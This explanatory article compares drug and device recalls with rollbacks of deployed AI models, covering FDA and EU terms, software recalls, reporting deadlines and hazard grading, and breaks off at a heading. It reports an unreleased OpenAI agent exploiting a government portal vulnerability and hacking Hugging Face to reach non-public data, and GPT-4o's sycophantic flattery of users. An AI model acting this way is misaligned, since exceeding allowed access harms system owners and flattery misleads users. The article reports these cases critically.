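# Recalls and withdrawals of drugs and medical devices, compared with the rollback of deployed AI models

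## What recall, correction, withdrawal and rollback mean

In a recall, a firm takes back or repairs a product already on the market, usually because the product is dangerous or breaks the law. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have defined the word precisely, along with several related measures, and they grade recalls by the danger to health. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models take comparable measures when a model already in use turns out to behave badly. They return users to an earlier version (a rollback), change the model's instructions, limit who may use it, or switch it off. The terms used in the two fields do not match exactly, and even within medicine the United States and the European Union use the same words differently.

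In November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to its customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood glucose. Some sensors gave readings below the true level, which could lead wearers to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. Abbott asked patients to check their serial numbers on a website, throw away any affected sensor and order a free replacement, and it asked distributors to return their stock. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In an announcement that the FDA also posted, Abbott estimated that the recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of them already expired or used. On February 4, 2026 the FDA placed the recall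 in Class I, the most serious of its three classes.

The other case, which involved no physical product, began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday, April 27 that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's messages, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had nothing to look up or send back. No regulator appears in OpenAI's account; the company judged the fault, chose the remedy and decided when it was complete.

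### The US terms

The FDA's definitions are in part 7 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition, carries the text as it stood in August 2026. In a recall, a firm removes or corrects goods that it has already put on the market, and the FDA believes that those goods break the law and would take legal action over them, for example by seizing them. A firm may remove or correct its product at any time and for any reason, but the action counts as a recall only if the FDA takes this view of the product.

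A correction is the repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling, destruction or inspection of a product without moving it to another location. Monitoring patients who carry a device also counts. A recall can consist of corrections alone, so products need not go back to the factory. The FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* describes recalls as removing products from the market, which is narrower than the regulation. Because corrections include destruction, the definition helps explain why Abbott's letter was titled a "correction" while the FDA's notice described a removal. A patient who throws away a sensor at home has destroyed it on the spot, while a distributor who ships stock back has taken part in a removal. For devices, the eCFR defines removal as physically moving the product away from its point of use.

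Market withdrawals and stock recoveries are not recalls. A market withdrawal is a firm's removal or correction of a distributed product over a violation too minor for legal action, or over no violation at all. The regulation gives ordinary stock rotation as an example, and the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2022* (2022), the handbook for its inspectors, adds theft. A stock recovery concerns a product that the firm has not marketed, or that has not left the firm's direct control. This means that the product is on premises the firm owns or controls, and that the firm has released no part of the lot for sale or use.

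These definitions don't legally apply to a general chatbot, because part 7 defines a "product" as something under the FDA's jurisdiction, such as a food, drug, device, cosmetic or tobacco product. Using the terms for GPT-4o is an analogy, useful mainly for showing where the two cases differ.

### The EU terms, and the trouble with "withdrawal"

The EU's Medical Device Regulation distinguishes recalls from withdrawals by where the device is. A recall is any measure aimed at getting back a device that has already reached the end user. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at stopping a device in the supply chain from going further onto the market. Neither definition depends on how serious the fault is.

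Repairs made on site therefore fall under a different term, "field safety corrective action". This is a step that a manufacturer takes, on technical or medical grounds, to prevent a serious incident with a device already on the market or make one less likely. The manufacturer announces it to users or customers in a field safety notice. Serious incidents include near misses that might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health. If a hospital technician replaces a faulty part at the bedside, a US regulator may well call that a recall. An EU regulator would call it a field safety corrective action but not a recall, because nobody is trying to get the device back.

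"Withdrawal" is the term most likely to mislead. In ordinary speech, a withdrawn drug is one that harmed people and is no longer sold. At the FDA, a market withdrawal is the mildest measure a firm can take with goods it has already distributed, and it may just involve replacing old stock with new. In EU device law, a withdrawal stops goods in transit, and the reason could be a lethal defect or a paperwork failure. Readers can learn very little from a press report that a company "withdrew" a product unless they know which sense the writer meant.

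The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, borrows the EU's definitions of recall and withdrawal and broadens recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as any measure aiming to achieve its return to the provider, "or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system made available to deployers. The Commission's original proposal covered only return to the provider, which makes little sense for software that runs on someone else's servers. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The 2026 amendments added definitions for small companies but did not change these two, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

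The definitions in Article 3 have some gaps. The article mentions corrective actions when defining post-market monitoring but does not define them, and it has no counterpart to the field safety notice. Its definition of recall covers systems made available to "deployers", the people or bodies that use a system under their own authority other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who chats with a bot at home is not a deployer. Article 3 also distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models on which developers build such systems, and defines recall and withdrawal only for systems.

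### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to compute an answer. If the model is hosted, the file stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and the user receives only the output. The user's message travels to those computers over the internet, the developer's software adds the system prompt, and whichever version of the model the developer has in service writes a reply. Many developers also run a safety classifier, a separate and smaller model that blocks or reroutes risky requests and answers.

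Changing the weights means more training. For ChatGPT, this is a long process of fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from scores on its replies), followed by evaluations, hands-on checks and a trial with a small group of users. A developer can change other parts of the chain much faster.

- **Version.** The developer can point traffic at an older set of weights, provided it has kept them. This is a rollback, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first notice on the affair, used the phrase "rolled back" in just this sense.
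- **System prompt.** New instructions take effect within hours, but the trained tendency is still there underneath. OpenAI claimed only that its Sunday edit was meant to mitigate much of the harm, and it went ahead with the rollback the next day.
- **Safety classifier.** The developer can add one or make it stricter. Cruder filters do similar work: after a wave of fake pictures of politicians, the image service Midjourney refused requests containing the word "arrested".
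- **Access.** The developer can close a feature, a group of accounts or a whole country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the Italian data protection authority, and reopened it once it had met the authority's demands.

Businesses that build products on a hosted model often want it to stay the same, so developers also offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions that customers can keep using. A rollback in a chat app therefore does not help a customer whose software calls a faulty snapshot. That customer stays exposed until it switches to another version or the developer shuts the snapshot down.

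An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can copy and run it. The developer can still take down its own download page and fix any version it hosts. It cannot edit the system prompt on other people's computers, and a classifier works there only if those people choose to run it.

### Four hard examples

Under the US rule, the rollback of OpenAI's April 25 update to GPT-4o fits a correction better than a stock recovery, since OpenAI modified the product where it was. Goods count as recoverable stock only if the firm has released no part of the lot for sale or use, and OpenAI had released the update to ChatGPT users. The model's weights never left computers that OpenAI had arranged to use, but if that were enough to make the rollback a stock recovery, no action on a hosted model could ever be a recall, however many people the model had hurt. Whether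 the correction would be a recall or a market withdrawal depends on whether the product broke a law that a regulator would enforce, and there was no such finding about the chatbot's flattery. Under the AI Act, switching off the April 25 version looks like "disabling the use" of a system only if each version is a separate system. If the system is ChatGPT, it stayed in service all weekend and nothing was disabled. The edit to the system prompt disabled nothing on either reading.

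Stock recovery is the closest term for shelving a model before release, if any term is needed, but it can be hard to decide what counts as release. OpenAI's review process includes trials in which a small number of real users get the candidate model, and a developer that pulls a model after such a trial has already released some of the lot for use. Under the AI Act, a withdrawal requires a system "in the supply chain", which hardly describes a file that only the developer's staff have touched. Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. The Act therefore has no term for shelving a model before release, though doing so may prevent more harm than any later recall.

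Published model weights resemble a sold medical product in that they have left the firm's hands, but the analogy weakens when the developer tries to remove them from use. About half of Abbott's US sensors were no longer a danger by the time of the announcement because they had expired or been used up. Weights do not expire, and sending a copy back to the developer leaves the original in place. Every holder would need to delete the file, which in FDA terms is destruction in place and so a correction, but the developer may not know who the holders are. A public request to delete the weights might still qualify as a recall under the AI Act even if nobody complied, because the Act's definition depends on what a measure is "aiming to achieve". However, the definition covers systems rather than models, so it fits more comfortably the products that other companies have built on the weights. Removing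 the download page is closer to a withdrawal, though the same distinction between models and systems applies.

Suppose a developer retires an old model because few customers use it and it is expensive to run. The FDA would class the equivalent action for a medical product as a market withdrawal, because there is no violation. Under EU device law it would not be a field safety corrective action, because the manufacturer is not acting to prevent an incident. The AI Act, however, counts any measure aiming to take a system out of service as a recall, whatever the reason. Read literally, that includes every routine retirement of a system that businesses use. The drafters probably did not intend this, and it would make a count of AI recalls close to useless as a measure of safety. A model may also be both expensive and faulty, and its developer can avoid the word "recall" by citing only the expense.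 For a medical product, the FDA decides whether the action is a recall, whatever the firm calls it.

### Who can start an action

US recalls begin in one of three ways. A firm can act on its own initiative, and the FDA asks it to report the action immediately if the firm believes that the product breaks the law. The FDA can also request a recall, which its policy reserves for urgent situations. It must first determine that a distributed product presents a risk of illness, injury or gross deception of consumers, that the firm has not begun a recall, and that the agency needs to act to protect the public. If the firm refuses, the FDA usually goes to court, for example to seize the goods. The third way is for the FDA to order a recall where a statute gives it that power, as it does for medical devices and controlled substances, according to FDA inspectors' instructions.

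Under EU device law, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its device does not comply must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it or recall it, and must tell the authorities if the risk is serious. Distributors must report their suspicions to the companies above them in the supply chain and help ensure that the manufacturer takes the right action. If the manufacturer will not cooperate, or provides incomplete or incorrect documents, the national authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the device until the manufacturer cooperates or provides complete and correct documents, according to EUR-Lex. The GPT-4o rollback began in the first of the American ways, except that OpenAI had no equivalent of the FDA to notify.

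## When a software fix counts as a recall

A firm can carry out a recall by sending out new software, because a product can be corrected wherever it is. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to do this for about two million cars. Under US device law, a change that corrects a violation is generally a recall, even if the repair is quick and customers notice nothing, while a change to a device that already complies with the law is only an improvement.

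### The FDA's test

*Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) is the FDA's non-binding guidance for manufacturers on telling the two apart. Firms had trouble recognising when they were carrying out a recall, and the agency thought this delayed warnings to the public. No statute or regulation defined an enhancement, so the FDA defined it as a change that improves a device's performance or quality and does not remedy a violation.

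When a firm is correcting or removing a medical device already on the market, or considering doing so, it asks whether the existing version violates the law. The device may fail to meet its specifications or to perform "as represented". Its labelling may be false or misleading, or lack adequate directions for use. The firm may also have broken another FDA rule, such as the requirements for its quality system. A change that remedies any of these violations would generally be a recall.

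For software, the phrase "as represented" causes most of the difficulty. It means that the FDA judges the device against its maker's own claims, as several paired examples in the guidance illustrate.

| Product | Enhancement | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump software | The firm enlarges the display because users asked for it | The firm fixes a display that fails to show drug-delivery settings as represented |
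| Antigen test with a claimed sensitivity of 95% | The firm raises sensitivity from 95% to 98% | Sensitivity has slipped to 90%, and the firm brings it back to 95% |
| Implant with a claimed battery life of five years | A new supplier's battery lasts five and a half years | Batteries are failing and contributing to injuries, and the firm replaces them early |

The size of a technical change does not affect whether it counts as a recall. Raising a test's performance from 90% to 95% is a recall if the maker had promised 95%, but by the same reasoning it would be an enhancement if the maker had promised only 90%. If a calculation error in a pump's software gives patients too little fluid and the firm sends staff to hospitals to install a corrected version, the FDA would call that a recall by correction. Its reasoning does not depend on the staff visiting in person.

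The classification determines what the firm must report and record. If the violation may present a risk to health, the firm must report the recall to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, unless it has already reported the matter under certain other rules. If the firm need not report a correction, it must still keep a record of it for two years beyond the device's expected life. An enhancement requires no such report.

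### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, measured how often AI devices are recalled. In the second half of November 2024, they matched the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised to entries in the agency's recall database. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a device could have several events, and a recall covering several listed devices counted more than once. They found 182 events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the 950.

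Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recall events, and 44 involved delays or losses of function. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a model is unlikely to cause, so the recall of an AI device does not necessarily mean that its AI failed.

Seventy-nine recall events, or 43.4%, came within 12 months of clearance. Lee and colleagues put this at about double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k), the route that nearly all AI devices take. To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but it need not run a prospective trial on people. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because devices cleared in 2023 or 2024 had no time to accumulate late recalls, which pushes up the share of early ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up of recent devices was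 short. Even so, 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

In the study's best-known finding, devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or on patients' data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. However, a missing report does not prove that the maker skipped the test. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a recall hazard 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no difference, so a link between missing clinical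 evidence and recalls is plausible but not settled.

Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. If a maker repaired a faulty algorithm and classed the repair as an enhancement, the device would count as recall-free. The 6.3% figure therefore depends on how makers label their fixes as well as how often devices go wrong. Labelling might also help explain why publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch too early, but larger companies may also have more devices in use and more staff to report problems.

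### Agreeing changes in advance

Whether a fix is a recall depends on the old version, and is a separate question from whether the new version needs the FDA's permission. Even an enhancement, which is not a recall, may require a new application. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who want to retrain them as data accumulate. US law therefore allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes the plan describes, in the way it describes, without applying again.

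The FDA asks for three documents in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The first describes each planned change. The second, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third weighs the benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, summarises the final version that the FDA issued in August 2025.

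In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, software monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the maker updates the labelling, tells users and releases the model. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

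Whether a plan covers a change can also depend on the software's inputs and users. A plan for skin-lesion software may let the maker add smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification, but it does not cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients instead of clinicians. A planned change also falls outside the plan if the maker departs from the agreed method. In the FDA's ventilator example, the maker retrains the model as planned but has to judge it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must apply again.

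The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which should catch a gradual decline over many small updates. A change that departs from the authorised plan generally puts the device in violation of the law, so undoing it could count as a recall.

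Repairs of dangerous faults fit poorly into this arrangement. In 2024 the FDA also drafted guidance on such plans for devices generally, and according to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the draft would usually exclude changes that address safety issues or recalls. But the AI guidance prompts makers to consider whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update and resetting devices to an earlier version. A maker can therefore decide before release what would trigger a rollback.

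### Cars that recall themselves

The closest precedent for hosted AI models is the recall of cars with defective driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, oversees these recalls, and manufacturers file them even when they can send the repair over the air.

Tesla's 2023 recall concerned Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot driver-assistance system that helps steer the car. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which drivers or others alleged that Autopilot was in use, and had focused on 322 of them, according to AARP. The concern was that Autosteer's controls might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but on December 5 agreed to a recall, according to the trade publication Digital Dealer. The remedy was a free update that added controls and alerts.

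Besides releasing the update, Tesla had to file a report under Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations, on a form that NHTSA publishes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) identifies the manufacturer and the affected models with their production dates. It lists 2,031,220 vehicles as potentially involved and estimates that 100% of them have the defect. A design flaw in software is normally present in every copy, whereas a mechanical defect may affect only some of the cars in a recall.

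Tesla then had to keep reporting how many vehicles had been fixed. By July 29, 2024, it had counted 1,917,593 as remedied (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2025). More than 100,000 cars still lacked the fix then, over seven months after the filing, even though Tesla could send it wirelessly. By late January 2026, the count had reached 2,007,492, or nearly 99% (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026).

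Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is closer still to the developer of a hosted model, because it owns and runs every vehicle that uses its software. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that all 3,791 affected vehicles had this interim update by the end of the day. Waymo began a recall on April 24 even though it had no private owners to notify, and a full remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

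In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways the month before and kept them off while it worked on the software.

The problem continued, and in November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already sent out the intersection update but had not finished the closed-lane fix. Accounts differ on the size of the closed-lane recall. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488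 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, gives 4,488, while the report that The Machine Record cites gives 3,871, which matches the June figure and may be left over from it.

### The test applied to a chatbot

Although the FDA's rules do not cover general chatbots, suppose that a regulator applied the same test to them.

Suppose a developer retrains a model already on the market so that it writes better code and answers faster, and nobody has found that the old version fell short of any claim. This update is an enhancement, like the larger display on the infusion pump. Now suppose the update also stops the model from giving dangerously wrong drug doses, which the developer had said it would not give. The FDA's definition of an enhancement excludes changes that remedy a violation, and it makes no exception for fixes that arrive with improvements. The developer would be recalling the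 old version, regardless of what the release notes call the update. Model updates are often mixed in this way because retraining alters many behaviours at once.

A rollback looks more like a recall, since it usually aims to restore a quality that the product has lost. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o resembles the case of the antigen test whose maker brings it back from 90% to 95%. However, the test's maker had promised a number, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever represented how much ChatGPT would flatter people. The FDA accepts that a new failure mode may suggest a failure to perform as represented. A regulator could therefore argue that users of a general assistant may expect it not to encourage impulsive acts, though a developer could reply that it never promised this.

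### What the label adds, and the case against it

The recall label does little to speed up a repair that takes a day or less. Waymo, for example, had changed its cars before it began the recall. But the label does create a public record that the firm does not control. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o episode voluntarily and decided what to include. A device maker that reports a correction must describe the events that led to it, any injuries, the number of devices and everyone who received them, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. The FDA then lists recalls in a weekly public report.

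Someone outside the firm can also examine the stated cause. After the most serious recalls, the FDA may send inspectors to find the root cause. It instructs them to verify the firm's explanation, review its complaint file and ask whether similar complaints came in earlier. A fast patch is especially likely to need this scrutiny, since a developer can suppress a symptom within hours without knowing what caused it. Recall filings can also show the public that a problem is still open after the immediate danger has been reduced, as Waymo's did by separating the interim restriction from the final remedy.

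One objection to counting software fixes as recalls is that it makes normal upkeep look like failure. Device makers raised this objection when the FDA published its draft guidance in 2013. Medtech Insight's *FDA Recalls Guidance Seeks To Allay Manufacturer Anxieties About Device Safety Enhancements* describes their worry that improving a device would oblige them to recall the version already on sale. If so, a firm's safest course would be to leave a mediocre product alone. Waymo has tried to soften the word, describing the flooding fault as "an area of improvement" and the filing as a "voluntary software recall", while headlines announced the recall of a massive fleet, although the vehicles themselves had not been called in.

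The objection carries more weight for chatbots, because developers change them so often. If every fix needed a filing, important recalls would get lost among trivial ones, and developers might save up small repairs to avoid the paperwork. But the FDA's rules do not require a filing for every fix, since routine servicing and enhancements are not recalls, and a firm need not report a correction that poses no risk to health. Exempting too much would also be a mistake. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, pointed out in its coverage of the draft that a company could take back a defective product under the guise of improving it.

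The FDA's compromise works for devices because their makers must commit to an intended use and, usually, to measurable performance before selling them. Most chatbot developers make no comparable commitment. If the test were applied to chatbots unchanged, it would reward vagueness. A developer that published a maximum error rate could have to announce a recall, while a competitor that published nothing could make the same repair and call it an upgrade.

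## How a hazard is reported and graded

A regulator cannot judge whether a repair is a recall until somebody reports the hazard behind it. Device law sets deadlines for these reports, and AI laws have begun to do the same. In medicine, the regulator then grades the hazard by assigning a recall class, but AI models have no official equivalent. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own draft scale for grading one kind of AI hazard.

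### Reporting deadlines

The US deadline for reporting device repairs is in eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals*. The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets separate deadlines for reporting incidents and corrective actions. For AI, the main deadlines are in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The two state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones.

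| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US devices: 21 CFR part 806 | Correction or removal that reduces a risk to health, or remedies a violation that may present one | 10 working days after the firm starts the action |
| EU devices: Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Serious incident | 15 days after the manufacturer learns of it; 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious public health threat |
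| EU devices: the same article | Field safety corrective action | Before the action starts, except in urgent cases |
| EU high-risk AI systems: AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Frontier models: California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
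| Frontier models: New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |

Most reporting deadlines run from when the firm learns of an incident, but the deadline in part 806 runs from when the firm begins to act. A US manufacturer that knows of a fault and does nothing is therefore not late under part 806. A separate rule, part 803, partly covers that gap by requiring manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries within 30 calendar days of learning about them. EU authorities normally hear of a corrective action before it begins.

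The firm also makes the first judgement of how serious the hazard is. eCFR's *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* defines "risk to health" in nearly the same words the FDA uses for its two more serious recall classes. A firm that believes its fault belongs in the mildest class therefore does not have to report it, but must keep a record and have a designated person review its reasons for not reporting.

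Firms often delay a report because they lack some of the facts or fear that it will look like a confession. Part 806 lets a firm file without some of the required information if it explains why the information is missing and when the firm will provide it. The EU's rules for devices and for high-risk AI systems also allow an incomplete first report. Under Part 806, a report is not an admission that the device hurt anyone, and the firm may expressly deny that it did.

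Reporting deadlines do not help when a firm ignores them. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes a blanket for warming hypothermia patients that sometimes became too hot and burned their skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. An FDA investigator discovered this during a factory inspection in 2023. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall that December.

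The AI laws also leave out many incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring but usually not general chatbots. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, to cover deaths and injuries from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

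### The Australian portal incident

An incident in Australia shows what can happen when no clear deadline applies. In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model as an agent, which carries out a task in several steps by itself, using tools such as a web connection. The task was to find public figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent could not get the figures by the normal route. It used a vulnerability it found in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a national health insurance portal, to open non-public files. The files included no individual patient records.

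The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to June 18. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on September 10, in an email to a publicly listed address. The email described "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" and offered to brief the agency's security team. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had logged the breach by August 12 and that its September email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

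Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Early reports can be wrong, and false alarms waste other people's time. But Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Device makers have had to report problems with partial information since the 1990s.

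A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI knew of the breach by August 12, a 15-day limit would have required a report by August 27, two weeks earlier than the actual one, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by August 15. Neither would have shortened the eight weeks before August 12, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. The company found the breach while reviewing old training incidents, after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models. It has since used about 7,000 dedicated processors to process about 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day, and has informed over 100 organisations of incidents.

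The agency could not make up for this. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. A hospital can often see that a pump has failed, but a website's owner may be unable to tell that an AI agent has been inside it, so the developer's monitoring is the main source of reports.

The AI laws in the table probably would not have required a report either, because the agent injured nobody, the files were statistical, and no one had placed the model on the market. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. A rule written for products in use would miss a case like this one, because the hazard arose during a test.

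### The health hazard evaluation

When the FDA learns of a possible recall, a committee of its scientists evaluates the danger. The committee must consider six factors and may consider others. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reproduces the six factors from the regulation, and the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* adds a worksheet and a list of questions for each factor.

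- **Injuries so far.** The committee looks for evidence linking deaths, injuries or illnesses to the product. It checks whether the people harmed had followed the directions on the label. If they had, it tries to establish whether the cause was a malfunction, the product's quality or design, or the directions themselves.
- **Existing conditions.** Diabetes or a heart problem may make a person more vulnerable to the defect. It may also disguise the harm, and other treatments for the condition may increase or reduce the risk.
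- **Groups at risk.** The committee considers how often infants, elderly people, pregnant women, surgical patients and others use the product, and pays particular attention to whoever is in most danger. It also considers whether doctors could monitor them.
- **Seriousness.** The manual's scale has five levels, from life-threatening to none. "Severe" means a permanent, significant disability, and "limited" means a minor, passing one or an annoying complaint.
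- **Likelihood.** The committee compares the number of known injuries with the product's total use, for example the number of devices implanted. If nobody has been hurt yet, it estimates the likelihood for each group.
- **Consequences.** These can be immediate or long-term. The committee also notes whether patients have another treatment available.

The manual has no formula for combining the answers. The committee writes a reasoned summary, and the FDA assigns a class based mainly on how serious and how likely the harm is. On request, an FDA unit also checks whether removing a drug would disrupt treatment, but the manual keeps that assessment separate so that a possible shortage does not lower the hazard grade.

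A recall is in Class I if there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm to health. GAO gives the example of blood pumps whose catheters pierced the wall of the heart's left ventricle, leading to serious injuries and deaths.

A recall is Class II if the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or if the probability of serious harm is remote. In one Class II recall, a firm had packed knee, ankle and hip implants in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation. This can make an implant wear out or fail sooner, and the patient might then need another operation.

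In Class III, the product is not likely to cause any harm to health. For example, one manufacturer printed the date of manufacture instead of the expiry date on the packaging of a breathing circuit, so users would have thrown the product away too soon.

The FDA's recall classes are easy to misread because the agency also sorts devices into classes, and that scale runs the other way. Class III covers the least serious recalls but the riskiest devices.

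A recall's class also does not determine the remedy. In 2022 the FDA put the recall of a silicone endotracheal tube, which could obstruct a patient's airway, in Class I, the highest class, where it remained. The manufacturer had at first given customers updated advice on handling an obstruction. It did not tell them to remove the tubes and stop using them until July 2024, after 77 complaints.

### How long the FDA takes to classify a recall

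Under the manual, the committee should finish its evaluation within two working days of receiving a recommendation, unless it needs more information. The recall unit should normally classify the recall within two days after that. If the product has already left distribution channels, the committee has five working days to finish its evaluation. It can reuse an earlier evaluation of a nearly identical defect.

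A recall has usually been under way for weeks before the FDA classifies it. For device recalls that began in fiscal year 2020, GAO found an average of 45 business days between the start of a Class I recall and its classification. By 2024 the average had fallen to 32. Class III recalls took an average of 81 business days to classify in 2021 and 33 in 2024.

The firm's 10 working days for reporting and the FDA's four days of evaluation and classification account for less than half of those 32 days. Some of the remaining time may be spent collecting the facts needed for a recommendation, such as the lot numbers, the distribution pattern and the injuries. A patient using one of Abbott's glucose sensors who waited for the grade before acting would have been delayed by over two months.

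A firm can start a recall before the FDA grades it, which makes this delay less harmful. Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of the 3,934 device recalls that GAO counted over fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The FDA can also list a recall publicly as "not yet classified". The grade matters more later. For example, the FDA's device centre must agree before the agency closes a Class I recall, while officials in the inspections office can close a Class II or III recall alone.

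Class II accounted for 88% of the recalls in GAO's count, Class I for about 9% and Class III for 3%. Class II can include both a rash that clears up within a week and a fatal failure that almost never happens. A similar scale for AI would probably put most cases in the middle unless it had finer boundaries there.

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, sorts defective medicines into four classes, each with a set response. Class 1 covers defects that threaten life or pose a serious risk to health, and requires immediate action. Class 2 covers defects that could cause less serious harm, and requires action within 48 hours. Class 3 covers medicines that are unlikely to cause harm but that the firm is recalling for another reason, and requires action within five days. Under Class 4, the medicine stays on the shelf, and the MHRA warns pharmacists and doctors to use it with caution because of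 a minor defect, such as an error in the leaflet. The FDA's class describes how dangerous a product is, while the MHRA's also sets how quickly pharmacists must act.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

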